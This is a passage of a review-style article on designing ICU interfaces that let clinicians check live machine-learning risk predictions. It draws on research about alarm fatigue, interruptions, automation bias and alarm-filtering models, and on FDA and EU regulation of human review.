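# Interfaces that let intensive care clinicians check live machine-learning predictions without overload

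## What clinicians check, and what makes checking hard

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose heart, lungs or other organs may fail within minutes or hours. Sensors measure these patients around the clock, and nurses and doctors stay close enough to act at once. Some hospitals now run, or are testing, machine-learning models that use these measurements to estimate, every minute or so, how likely a patient is to get worse. The estimates are sometimes wrong, so a clinician has to judge whether to believe them, usually while busy with another task.

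Suppose a nurse is looking after a child on the second day after heart surgery. While the nurse is changing a syringe of medication, a line on the bedside screen climbs from low to high, which means the model now puts the child at high risk of cardiac arrest. The child is pink and asleep, and heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level have barely moved in an hour. The measurements may contain a pattern that nobody at the bed has noticed, or a loose sensor may have pushed the score up. The nurse cannot tell which from the line alone, and still has to finish changing the syringe.

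### The unit, the signals and the model

Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026), in *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, spent three days in a unit for patients recovering from heart and chest surgery and interviewed 14 of its staff: seven nurses, three physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and four physicians. Their experience of intensive care ranged from one month to 22 years. Any of them might be the one checking the risk line. Checking starts from the clinician's own assessment of the patient, and newer staff have less experience to base that assessment on.

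Much of what clinicians watch arrives continuously. Electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's rate and rhythm, a clip on a finger measures oxygen in the blood, and a thin tube in an artery can measure blood pressure beat by beat. A ventilator, the machine that breathes for a patient, measures the pressure and volume of each breath. Laboratory results come in hours apart, and some of the most useful information (skin colour, restlessness, what the surgeon said this morning) may never reach a computer.

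Barry and colleagues distinguish static predictions, which a program makes once from the data collected so far, from real-time predictions, which it updates as the data change. The model they are planning would use age and other personal details, known risk factors, laboratory results, vital signs, staff observations and medications. It would give each patient a separate risk score for each of several complications, including kidney injury, stroke and a long time on a ventilator. Other models predict deterioration more broadly, meaning a worsening that may lead to emergency treatment, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death.

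A real-time model repeatedly collects the latest measurements, computes a score (typically a number between 0 and 1), and stores it with the time. The series of scores for one patient is the prediction stream. The screen may show fewer scores than the model produces. *RiskFix* (Morgenshtern, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a software package built with clinicians at a children's heart ICU, assumes that several new scores will accumulate between two display updates (the refresh interval), so data scientists must choose whether to show the newest score or a summary of the batch.

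For a model that predicts deterioration, the score at time t is an estimate of

P(deterioration between t and t + h | measurements up to t),

where h is the horizon, the stretch of future that the prediction covers. This has an awkward consequence for anyone asked whether a score is right. If a model gives many patients a score of 0.3 and the score is accurate, about three in ten of them will deteriorate and seven will not. One patient's outcome can therefore neither confirm nor refute a score of 0.3. What a clinician at the bed can do is more modest: compare the prediction with his or her own assessment of the patient, and accept, correct or reject it. That is what checking means here.

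### The steps of checking

In Morgenshtern and colleagues' breakdown of the mental work, clinicians form their own judgement of the situation, take in the model's prediction, and compare the two. Giving feedback is optional and takes extra time. If the decision is counted separately, there are five steps.

Of these, forming a judgement takes the most effort. The nurse has to look at the child, read the monitor, and recall what the numbers were an hour ago and which drugs have been given since. Ideally, the nurse does this before seeing the score. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a well-calibrated user as one who forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one item of evidence, and verifies any disagreement. Sánchez offers this as one end of a conceptual spectrum and has not observed such users as a group. In the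 scene above, the order was already wrong because the line made the nurse look up.

Clinicians can read a prediction at a glance if they know which risk the number measures, over how many hours, and how old the data are. Working these out each time takes attention away from the patient. Morgenshtern and colleagues warn against showing a new prediction every second, and equally against showing only the latest one, which hides whether the risk has been climbing or has just jumped.

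To compare the model's assessment with their own, the nurse has to keep both in mind while looking for the reason they differ. The nurse may have missed something, or may know something that isn't in the model's data, such as that a colleague cleared the child's airway two minutes ago and disturbed the readings. The nurse has written nothing down at this stage, so any interruption means starting again.

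Clinicians then decide separately whether to believe the score and whether to do anything. A doctor may think a high score is probably wrong but still order a blood test, because missing a bleed would be much worse than running an unnecessary test.

The last step, recording an annotation, is the easiest to skip. An annotation is a correction, label or written comment that a clinician attaches to a prediction or to a stretch of patient data. To make one, the clinician has to look away from the patient and turn an impression only partly put into words into a click or a sentence, and doing so seldom helps that clinician. The staff Barry and colleagues interviewed wanted any new system to limit charting, clicking and alarms.

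Morgenshtern and colleagues estimate that checking a prediction takes at least several dozen seconds. The clinicians who worked with them chose a 30-second refresh interval because they estimated that they need roughly that long to evaluate a patient. At one update every 30 seconds, a 12-hour shift brings 1,440 predictions for a single patient, and checking every one would fill the whole shift. At one update a minute, it would still fill half. Clinicians can't check every prediction in a live stream, so the design of every interface determines, explicitly or by default, which predictions get their attention.

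Morgenshtern and colleagues argue that an expert can validate a prediction only at the moment it appears, before more predictions arrive and the situation resolves, so clinicians cannot put off checking until a quieter hour. One reason is that by the end of the shift the nurse no longer remembers how the child looked at 10:40. Another is hindsight bias. People who know how a case ended tend to think the ending was foreseeable, and they revise their earlier assessment to match.

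Treatment also makes predictions harder to check, because it can prevent the predicted event. Suppose the nurse calls a doctor, who finds fluid pressing on the child's heart and drains it, and the arrest never happens. Anyone who later compares the score with the outcome will count a false alarm, although the warning was correct and useful.

### Overload, interruption and misplaced trust

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's working memory and attention. Sánchez gives the usual estimate that working memory holds about four chunks of information at once. A nurse who is keeping in mind a drug dose, a pressure limit, a blood result due at noon and a parent's question has no room left to remember the shape of a risk graph.

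An interruption makes a person suspend one task for another before finishing the first. For example, a ventilator alarm sounds at the next bed while a nurse is comparing a child's score with the child's condition. Two minutes later, the nurse has to start the comparison again, or continues without noticing that a step is missing. A prediction stream meant to help clinicians concentrate on the right patient can also interrupt them.

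Alarm fatigue means that clinicians respond to alarms more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. If the last nine risk alerts needed no action, a nurse may silence the tenth without looking at the patient.

Automation bias is the opposite problem and takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. For example, a faulty sensor raises the score, and a doctor starts a drug that the child does not need. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the score stays low all night, and nobody notices that the child has stopped passing urine. Errors of omission are harder to design against because nothing happens on the screen to make a clinician pause and reconsider.

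Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. For example, a doctor who would have put the risk at 10 per cent might see a model's score of 60 per cent, disagree with it, and still say 35 per cent. So a clinician's stated disagreement with a model is weak evidence of independent judgement if the clinician saw the model's number first.

Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Raising the threshold so that fewer alerts sound should reduce alarm fatigue, but it also means longer periods without an alert. Staff who have learned that the alerts are usually right may come to assume that a patient is doing well when no alert sounds.

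### Two reasons to check

Clinicians check predictions to protect the patient they are treating. Their checks can also produce labels, records of the right answer at a given moment, which data scientists use to test and improve the model. Morgenshtern and colleagues build their design around sending predictions from the model to clinicians and corrections from clinicians to the people who maintain the model.

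Intensive care sensors produce a lot of data, but few records reliably label a patient's risk at each moment, and patients reach cardiac arrest by many different routes. Morgenshtern and colleagues conclude that only a human expert can validate predictions in such a setting. Individual vigilance does not make up for the missing records, however. Sánchez notes that a clinician can recognise an outright contradiction at the bedside, but a model's poor performance across a whole population of patients can go unnoticed in routine use. The review's example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in hospital use. In an independent test, it had an area under the curve of 0.63. This measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

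An interface designed solely to help the patient would ask clinicians for a response only when the answer might change treatment, so almost all of its labels would come from high scores. From those labels, data scientists could learn how often the model raises false alarms but almost nothing about the patients it misses. To learn about those patients, they would also have to ask about hours when scores are low, when clinicians gain least from answering.

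The two purposes conflict more sharply over timing. If a child may be about to arrest, the high score should appear at once. But to give a clean label, the clinician must commit to an estimate before seeing the score. A label anchored to the score partly repeats the model's output, so retraining on such labels reinforces the model's mistakes. The two purposes also favour different forms of answer. In a few seconds, a clinician can judge only about as finely as "low", "medium" or "high". A written comment explaining a disagreement takes far longer, but a data scientist needs it to see which piece of information the model lacked. If the clinician judges in coarse categories every half minute and the model computes finer scores more often, it is unclear how the feedback should apply to the scores in between, a question Morgenshtern and colleagues leave open.

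An interface can treat a clinician's silence as agreement, so that clinicians don't have to confirm every prediction. But a nurse may be silent because they are at another bed and haven't seen the prediction, and the interface then records the same label as if they had considered it and agreed.

### What regulators expect of human review

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a person can review its recommendations. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software on four conditions, one of which is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. In its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition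 because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The agency's examples of software that remains a device include a program that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration and alerts staff. A model that does the same every minute would probably also count as a device. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, citing a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

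Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias. The high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. That date may not hold for bedside models. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reported that the Commission wants to move medical devices to a part of the Act with lighter duties, in a package that also revises the device rules. Parliament had not yet voted on the device reform in late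 November 2026, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) said the vote would be in December.

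## Bedside monitor alarms and alarm fatigue

Intensive care staff were checking live machine output long before prediction models reached the bedside. An ordinary patient monitor compares each new measurement with an upper and a lower limit, and raises an alarm when the measurement stays outside them for a few seconds. It also checks the electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the heartbeat, for dangerous rhythms, and gives technical alarms when a sensor slips or a signal becomes noisy. A nurse then has to decide whether the alarm is true and whether it requires action. Checking a risk score is much the same task, and hospitals have been learning how it can go wrong since the late 1960s.

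### A month of alarms in San Francisco

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) is the classic count of intensive care monitor alarms. The researchers recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for the 31 days of March 2013. They included all 461 patients treated in the units' 77 beds that month. They also counted silent text messages, which earlier researchers had ignored, because nurses see those too and have to decide whether to respond.

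The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. Of these, 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two such patients would hear one about every four minutes, and any of them might interrupt a task.

The commonest alarm, with 854,901 instances, was for premature heartbeats. Doctors once gave drugs to suppress these beats, so manufacturers built monitors to look for them. In 1989 a large trial found that patients on the drugs died more often than patients on placebo. Doctors stopped treating the beats, but the alarm is still there. (San Francisco had at least made it silent.)

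Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 audible alarms of six rhythm types against the stored waveforms and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32 per cent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, to 97 per cent for one kind of slow rhythm. On a random sample of 300 alarms, pairs of judges agreed 95 per cent of the time.

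One patient could have skewed that figure, having produced 5,725 of the judged alarms, or 45 per cent. The patient's heartbeat made only small waves in most of the ECG, so the monitor kept missing beats. Even if all of those alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

A true alarm may still need no action. Ventricular tachycardia, for example, is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can kill. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for it, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

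### Recent counts

The largest recent counts come from outside adult intensive care. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025) counted 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments over two months of 2023. About 85 per cent were technical. In the two busier departments, an alarm went off every 30 seconds on average, or 17 to 18 per nurse per hour. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, with a median of 9,993 per baby over the whole period of monitoring.

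The best newer figure for intensive care comes from VTaC, a public collection of 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three American hospitals, each labelled by experts. In VTaC, 71 per cent of the alarms are false, compared with 87 per cent for the same alarm in San Francisco. This difference is weak evidence of progress because VTaC leaves out alarms that the experts were uncertain how to label. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026) report in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* that 72 to 99 per cent of alarms needed no action in older studies, and up to 94 per cent in recent reviews.

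### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Bad engineering is to blame for some of the San Francisco alarms, but even a good detector would raise many false alarms when the events it is meant to detect are rare.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 assessments, and 10 of them fall shortly before a real deterioration. Its sensitivity, the share of real events it flags, is 85 per cent. Its specificity, the share of uneventful assessments it leaves unflagged, is 95 per cent. The model flags 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 of the real events. It also flags 5 per cent of the 990 uneventful assessments, which is 49.5. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is then

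8.5 / (8.5 + 49.5) ≈ 0.15.

About 85 per cent of the alerts are false, although the model correctly classifies 95 per cent of uneventful assessments. A nurse would have to check roughly seven flagged patients to find one who is getting worse. Raising sensitivity to 100 per cent increases the positive predictive value to only 17 per cent, whereas raising specificity from 95 to 99 per cent increases it to 46 per cent.

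Repeating the assessment produces more false alerts. The table shows this for one patient who stays stable all day, assuming the model's specificity remains 95 per cent at every assessment.

| Time between assessments | Assessments per day | False alerts per day | Specificity needed for one false alert per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 1.2 | 95.8% |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 4.8 | 99.0% |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 14.4 | 99.7% |
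| 1 minute | 1,440 | 72 | 99.93% |

If a model with 95% specificity assessed each of 20 stable patients every five minutes, it would produce 288 false alerts a day. A specificity that looks excellent in a study of single assessments can therefore be far too low for continuous monitoring.

The table gives averages, but false alerts come in runs. A loose sensor that causes a false alert at 10:00 will probably cause another at 10:05, and a nurse may treat a dozen such alerts as one nuisance. The reported alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers count these runs. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026), on a model for intensive care, divides each stay into eight-hour blocks and counts at most one alarm per block. This limits the count to three alarms per bed per day, so its figures are not comparable with the 187 from San Francisco.

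### Slower responses after many false alarms

Alarm fatigue is plausible but hard to measure, and the best direct evidence comes from video. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. They timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after an alarm that might signal a threat to life sounded with no clinician present. They also counted how many alarms needing no action the same patient had triggered in the two hours before each of these alarms.

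Nurses took longer to respond after 30 to 79 such alarms than after 0 to 29, and longer still after 80 or more. The pattern held in intensive care and on the ward. Across all these alarms, the median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

Alarm fatigue is one explanation for the slower responses. Another is that the patients with the most alarms had the busiest nurses, and the sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload. The nurses may also have been behaving sensibly, since someone who has answered four alarms at the same bed and found only a baby moving has good reason to walk more slowly to the fifth. The footage does not show whether nurses slowed down for this reason or from fatigue, and it contained too few real emergencies to show whether the delay harmed anyone.

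Staff in the Swedish emergency departments confirmed level 1 alarms after a median of 11 seconds and level 2 alarms after 132 seconds. Based on the figures in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, confirmation would have taken about 21 seconds longer for level 2 alarms in an hour with 100 extra alarms, but less than one second longer for level 1. Staff under pressure seem to have kept responding quickly to level 1 alarms while letting level 2 alarms wait. However, confirming an alarm does not necessarily mean examining the patient.

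*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) found that intensive care nurses responded effectively to only 38.9 per cent of alarms. In the other cases, they silenced the alarm, responded late, ignored it, or switched it off without looking for the cause. After the hospital introduced an alarm manual, the figure rose to 46.9 per cent.

Questionnaires measure how tired of alarms people say they are, but they cannot show whether anyone responded more slowly. Ferreira and colleagues include a Turkish survey of 592 nurses, from intensive care and other wards, which identified false alarms as the main cause of alarm fatigue. The questionnaires are also hard to compare. Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, found no standard measure of alarm fatigue.

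### Limits, delays and combined signals

The simplest way to reduce excess alarms is to adjust the limits for each patient. One San Francisco patient had a persistent irregular heart rhythm and a rate of 130 to 135 beats per minute. The hospital's default upper limit was 130, and nobody changed it. The monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should detect such a pattern and offer the nurse a new limit, then offer to restore the old one when treatment has slowed the heart.

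Results from actual units are mixed. In one children's unit that Ferreira and colleagues review, staff shifted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15 per cent, and alarms needing no action fell by up to 43 per cent. In another project, the total number of alarms rose after staff tailored the limits. These results don't show whether patients were better off, which the studies in the review rarely measured. Tailoring also takes work, because someone has to revisit the limits as the patient's condition changes. At the hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed, nurses needed a physician's order to change a limit.

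Clinicians may also widen alarm limits because they have given up on the alarms. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* (2025) reports observations of nurses in a children's unit moving alarm limits to very high or low values, or turning the alarm off, to stop the beeping. In a settings log alone, these changes might look like careful tailoring.

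Delaying the sound briefly works because many alarms end by themselves. In the Kenyan newborn unit, 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis of stored data in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds could have cut alarms by 70 per cent. Because the analysis did not follow patients in real time, it could not test whether the extra ten seconds would harm patients. When Drew and colleagues published in 2014, they were completing a randomised trial that combined a 20-second delay on oxygen alarms with a slightly lower limit.

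The right delay depends on the alarm. If the San Francisco monitors had waited for ten seconds of ventricular tachycardia before sounding, they would have dropped 85 per cent of the 168 true alarms and still sounded for all 12 life-threatening episodes. Drew and colleagues reject a 30-second wait as too extreme because all 12 episodes were cardiac arrests, which would have gone on for half a minute before an alarm sounded. Oxygen readings and some slower ECG changes allow longer delays.

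Software can apply the same idea by requiring several abnormal results in a row before raising an alarm. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* gives the example of a wearable heart monitor that checks about 100,000 heartbeats a day. At a false-positive rate of 4.7 per cent, it would raise about 4,700 false alarms daily. Requiring five abnormal beats in a row would cut that by an estimated 90 per cent, to several hundred.

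Combining signals can stop false alarms before they sound. The San Francisco monitors received seven ECG leads, each a view of the heart from different electrodes, but displayed only two at the bedside. When a patient brushes their teeth, the movement can make six leads closely resemble a lethal rhythm while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. In 91 per cent of false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead showed a heartbeat. Better electrodes would have prevented few of the false alarms, since only 9 per cent of them occurred with a poor signal.

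This remedy can establish whether an event happened, but not whether it needs action. Chromik and colleagues distinguish technically false alarms from true alarms that need no action. They reviewed 69 technical projects and found that most of those meant to reduce the number of alarms dealt only with technically false ones. Even with perfect detection, San Francisco's nurses would still have had 156 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia that was too brief to treat.

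Hospitals often introduce several of these measures at once. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) found that benefits varied between studies, and found no evidence that bundles of measures work better than single ones. The paper also describes how long any improvement lasts as uncertain.

### Silencing an alarm by hand

Staff can also stop the sound themselves. The international standard for medical alarm systems, IEC 60601-1-8, distinguishes between audio pause, which stops the sound for a limited time, and audio off, which stops it until somebody restores it. During a pause, the visual signals continue, and the sound returns by itself if the problem is still there. The monitor keeps measuring in both cases. The standard's 2020 update also recommends what *User-Centered Redesign of Monitoring Alarms* describes as auditory icons,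 sounds that carry an intuitive meaning.

Pausing an alarm suits a nurse who is already at the bedside dealing with its cause. The decision stays with someone who can see the patient, and the pause expires, so a distracted nurse cannot leave the monitor silent all night. The danger is that staff may silence alarms without checking the patient. Drew and colleagues note that this may happen from the central station, and that American safety bodies have warned of deaths after alarm silencing. RiskFix, the software package for a children's heart unit, includes a similar pause for a display of predictions.

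### Filters and the alarm that mattered

A machine-learning filter analyzes the waveforms behind each alarm and either passes or suppresses it. The filter may suppress an important alarm without anyone knowing, because staff can't tell a suppressed alarm from no alarm.

Researchers test for this with stored alarms that experts have labelled. Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Role of a Deep-Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model*, trained a filter on VTaC. On alarms held out from training, it dismissed 459 of 536 false ones, but also 51 of 227 genuine ones. A hospital could hardly accept a filter that discards more than a fifth of its real ventricular tachycardia alarms. The result is partly due to the threshold, which Khanolkar and colleagues set by maximising a score that gives no extra weight to dismissing a genuine alarm.

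VTaC's own scoring rule gives extra weight to missed genuine alarms. It divides the correct decisions by the sum of the correct decisions, the false alarms let through, and five times the genuine alarms missed. The counts from Khanolkar and colleagues would score about 66 out of 100. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, reached 83 with a different model, though on different test alarms.

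Syed and Yasaei's software can retain an alarm, suppress it, or defer it for review. They set its thresholds so that, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than 5 per cent of suppressed alarms are genuine. They trained the model three times and tested each version on the same 482 alarms, 137 of them genuine. Each version suppressed between 256 and 265 alarms, of which one to three were genuine. On average, the versions suppressed 74.8 per cent of the false alarms and 1.5 per cent of the genuine ones.

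These numbers are impressive, but the guarantee covers only the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine. A clinician would want to know the share of genuine alarms that are suppressed. In a larger set of runs, relaxing the limit from 5 to 10 per cent raised the share of genuine alarms suppressed from 2.4 to 16 per cent. The guarantee also holds only on average. Among patients with no usable pulse or blood pressure signal, 7.5 per cent of suppressed alarms were genuine, compared with 2.9 per cent where all the signals were present. Syed and Yasaei point out that a hospital could choose not to suppress alarms for patients without these signals. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, although many came from the same recording.

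The expert labels record whether the rhythm was real, not whether it needed treatment, and Drew and colleagues found that 93 per cent of real episodes were too short to treat. The labels therefore do not show whether the three genuine alarms that the worst version silenced were all harmless or included a cardiac arrest.

A fair test would compare the filter with what tired people do without it. Suppose nurses respond promptly to a share p of genuine alarms on an unfiltered monitor and to a share q of those that a filter lets through, and that the filter silences a share m. More genuine alarms then get a prompt response only if

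q × (1 − m) > p.

If nurses respond promptly to 70 per cent of genuine alarms without a filter, a filter that silences 1.5 per cent of genuine alarms must raise that rate to just over 71 per cent for the remaining ones, so that as many get a prompt response as before. A filter that silences 22 per cent must raise it to about 90 per cent. Stored alarms can be used to measure the share of genuine alarms a filter silences. Measuring the response rates would take a trial on a working unit, because they depend on how nurses behave, including after the filter has removed most of the false alarms.

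## Interruptions during clinical tasks

Even a genuine alarm disrupts a nurse's work, because the nurse has to leave another task to answer it. The evidence that such interruptions cause clinical errors is weaker than their bad reputation in hospitals suggests.

### Counting interruptions and errors

In *Association of interruptions with an increased risk*, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010) followed 98 nurses on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals while they prepared and gave 4,271 doses of medication. Observers recorded interruptions and procedural failures, such as poor sterile technique. The researchers then compared what the nurses had given with the patients' charts to find clinical errors, such as a wrong dose.

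Each interruption was associated with 12.1 per cent more procedural failures and 12.7 per cent more clinical errors. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3 per cent for a dose without interruptions and 4.7 per cent for a dose with four.

In the raw data, nurses made a clinical error in 25.3 per cent of doses without interruptions and in 38.9 per cent of doses with three. But the rate across all doses was 25.0 per cent, so errors were slightly less common in interrupted doses as a whole than in uninterrupted ones. The association between interruptions and clinical errors must come from the minority of doses with several interruptions, or from the statistical adjustments.

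The same group then shadowed 36 emergency physicians in Sydney for 120 hours and reported the results in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018). The observers saw 28 of the physicians write 239 medication orders, and a pharmacist who had not seen the observers' records checked each order. The orders contained 181 legal or procedural errors, such as an unapproved abbreviation, and 27 clinical errors, such as a drug unsuitable for the patient's disease.

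Physicians made clinical errors 2.8 times as often when interrupted while prescribing (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 6.5), but interruptions had no detectable effect on procedural errors. Westbrook and colleagues suggest this is because choosing the right drug takes concentration, whereas writing the right abbreviation is nearly automatic. Multitasking was associated with 1.9 times as many procedural errors. The estimate for clinical errors was almost identical, but too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

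The physicians also took a test of working memory, in which they remembered letters while checking sums. Each extra 10 points, out of a possible 75, was associated with 19 per cent fewer errors. Physicians who had slept less than usual made clinical errors about 16 times as often, with a confidence interval from 5 to 56. The analysis had only 27 clinical errors, and only 11 sessions followed short sleep, so the direction of that result is more believable than its size.

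Neither study can establish that the interruptions caused the errors. A complicated order takes longer to write, which leaves more time for both interruptions and mistakes. Colleagues also ask more questions about very sick patients, whose medication is harder to get right. In the 2018 study, the researchers measured how busy the department was and used the patient's age as a rough sign of complexity, but did not directly measure how difficult each order was.

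Newer field research has not settled whether interruptions lead to more errors. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review, found several studies linking interruptions to workload and delay, but only one linking them to higher error rates. In *Interruptions and multitasking in anaesthesia nursing*, Hölzing, Heilgenthal and colleagues (2026) observed 19 nurses over 30 sessions and explored how interruptions related to the nurses' perceived risk of error, which is not a measure of actual errors.

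Experiments can directly test whether interruptions cause errors, and their results depend on the task. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014) found that significantly more nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic made medication errors when they were interrupted. By contrast, *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions did not measurably harm diagnosis.

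*Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation* is unusual in measuring how well people perform the task that interrupts them. Participants listened to a medical student describe a patient, then had to break off and read an electrocardiogram for signs of a heart attack. A clinician who has to stop and judge a score because of an alert is in roughly the same position. Switching tasks did not make participants' readings less accurate. People may recognise a pattern well enough after an interruption but lose their place in a task with many steps, and checking a prediction involves both kinds of work.

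### How nurses resume a task

*Interruption Management in the Intensive Care Unit* (Grundgeiger, Sanderson and colleagues, 2010), an eye-tracking study, relies on a theory called memory for goals, which holds that people pursue whichever goal is most active in memory. If an alarm sounds while a nurse is drawing up a drug, the nurse could use the moment before turning away to rehearse the next step. Once the nurse attends to the alarm, the goal of drawing up the drug starts to fade. The resumption lag is the time the nurse needs to recover that goal after dealing with the alarm. A visible cue, such as the half-filled syringe, shortens the lag by making the goal more active again.

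Grundgeiger and colleagues fitted intensive care nurses with glasses that recorded where they were looking, and obtained 27 hours of usable recordings from nine of them. Each nurse was caring for one sedated, ventilated patient. The researchers counted 570 distractions, about 21 an hour, but only 181 of these made a nurse stop their task. The nurses only glanced at most of the others, or dealt with them while continuing to work. Half of the 181 interruptions came from equipment.

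The researchers could measure the resumption lag for 93 interruptions. It averaged 1.1 seconds and never exceeded 6.7. The lag was longer after longer interruptions and after those that took the nurse to another spot. They stopped timing when the nurse first looked at something belonging to the old task, but a nurse can look at a risk graph within a second and still need much longer to remember what seemed wrong with it.

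Nurses avoided relying on memory in 68 of the 181 cases. They finished the task before responding (34 cases), kept hold of an object from the task, such as a syringe (31), or left a reminder in view (3). Holding on to an object is much harder at a computer. Nurses did it in 9 of 25 interruptions to medication tasks but only 2 of 62 to documentation. A clinician typing a comment on a prediction is in a similar position, so the software has to provide the reminder.

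In six cases the nurse forgot the task, though this doesn't show that any patient was harmed. One nurse never went back to it. In the other five cases, the interruption had taken the nurse somewhere else, and the nurse returned after about ten minutes on average, apparently because something they saw reminded them. Six lapses in 27 hours would come to two or three per nurse in a 12-hour shift, but the recordings covered only mornings, which are usually busier.

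Other experiments support parts of the theory. In *Effects of nested interruptions on task resumption*, 30 intensive care nurses entered orders on a computer. They resumed an order more slowly and less accurately when a second interruption came during the first than when the two came one after the other. *Prospective memory in the ICU* reports a simulation in which visual reminders helped nurses remember and carry out important tasks after a handover.

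On the real unit, however, neither looking at the old task during an interruption nor having longer to prepare shortened the resumption lag. Grundgeiger and colleagues infer that nurses rarely rehearse the interrupted task and rely on their surroundings to remind them of it. If so, the surroundings they return to matter most for resuming the task.

### When the screen changes in the meantime

A half-filled syringe stays half filled, whereas a live display may have changed by the time the nurse returns. If an interruption lasts L seconds and the display updates every R seconds, with L shorter than R, the chance that the display changes in between is

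L / R.

The interruptions in Grundgeiger and colleagues' analysis lasted 45 seconds on average. If a display refreshes every five minutes, an interruption of that length has a 15 per cent chance of spanning an update. The chance rises to 75 per cent if the display refreshes every minute. A display that refreshes every 30 seconds will always update at least once during the interruption, and half the time it will update twice.

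Suppose a nurse sees a score of 0.7, decides it is too high because the oxygen clip has slipped, and is halfway through typing a comment about this when an alarm sounds at the next bed. When the nurse returns, the score is 0.4. According to the theory, the nurse will take longer to resume the comment because the number that prompted it has gone. The nurse may also mistakenly compare an assessment made a minute ago with the new score. If the nurse finishes the comment, the software may attach it to the 0.4, and a data scientist will later read it as an objection to a prediction the nurse would have accepted.

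This can also happen at the bedside. The number is just as likely to update while a nurse spends 45 seconds writing a comment, and the nurse will probably be looking at the keyboard when it changes.

The software should therefore keep the score the nurse is judging, with its time, beside the unfinished comment, and show newer scores separately. RiskFix's pause is one way to do this. A nurse who returns to an old score could mistake it for the current one, so the display must show that the score is old and how long it has been held. These recommendations extend the theory beyond what Grundgeiger and colleagues observed, since they did not study a display of changing predictions.

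### Trials of "do not interrupt" vests

Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) tested whether preventing interruptions reduces medication errors in 29 units of four French hospitals (*Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*). They randomly assigned units to usual care or to blue "do not interrupt" vests for nurses, with a poster explaining the vests to visitors. Observers then watched nurses handle 6,026 doses.

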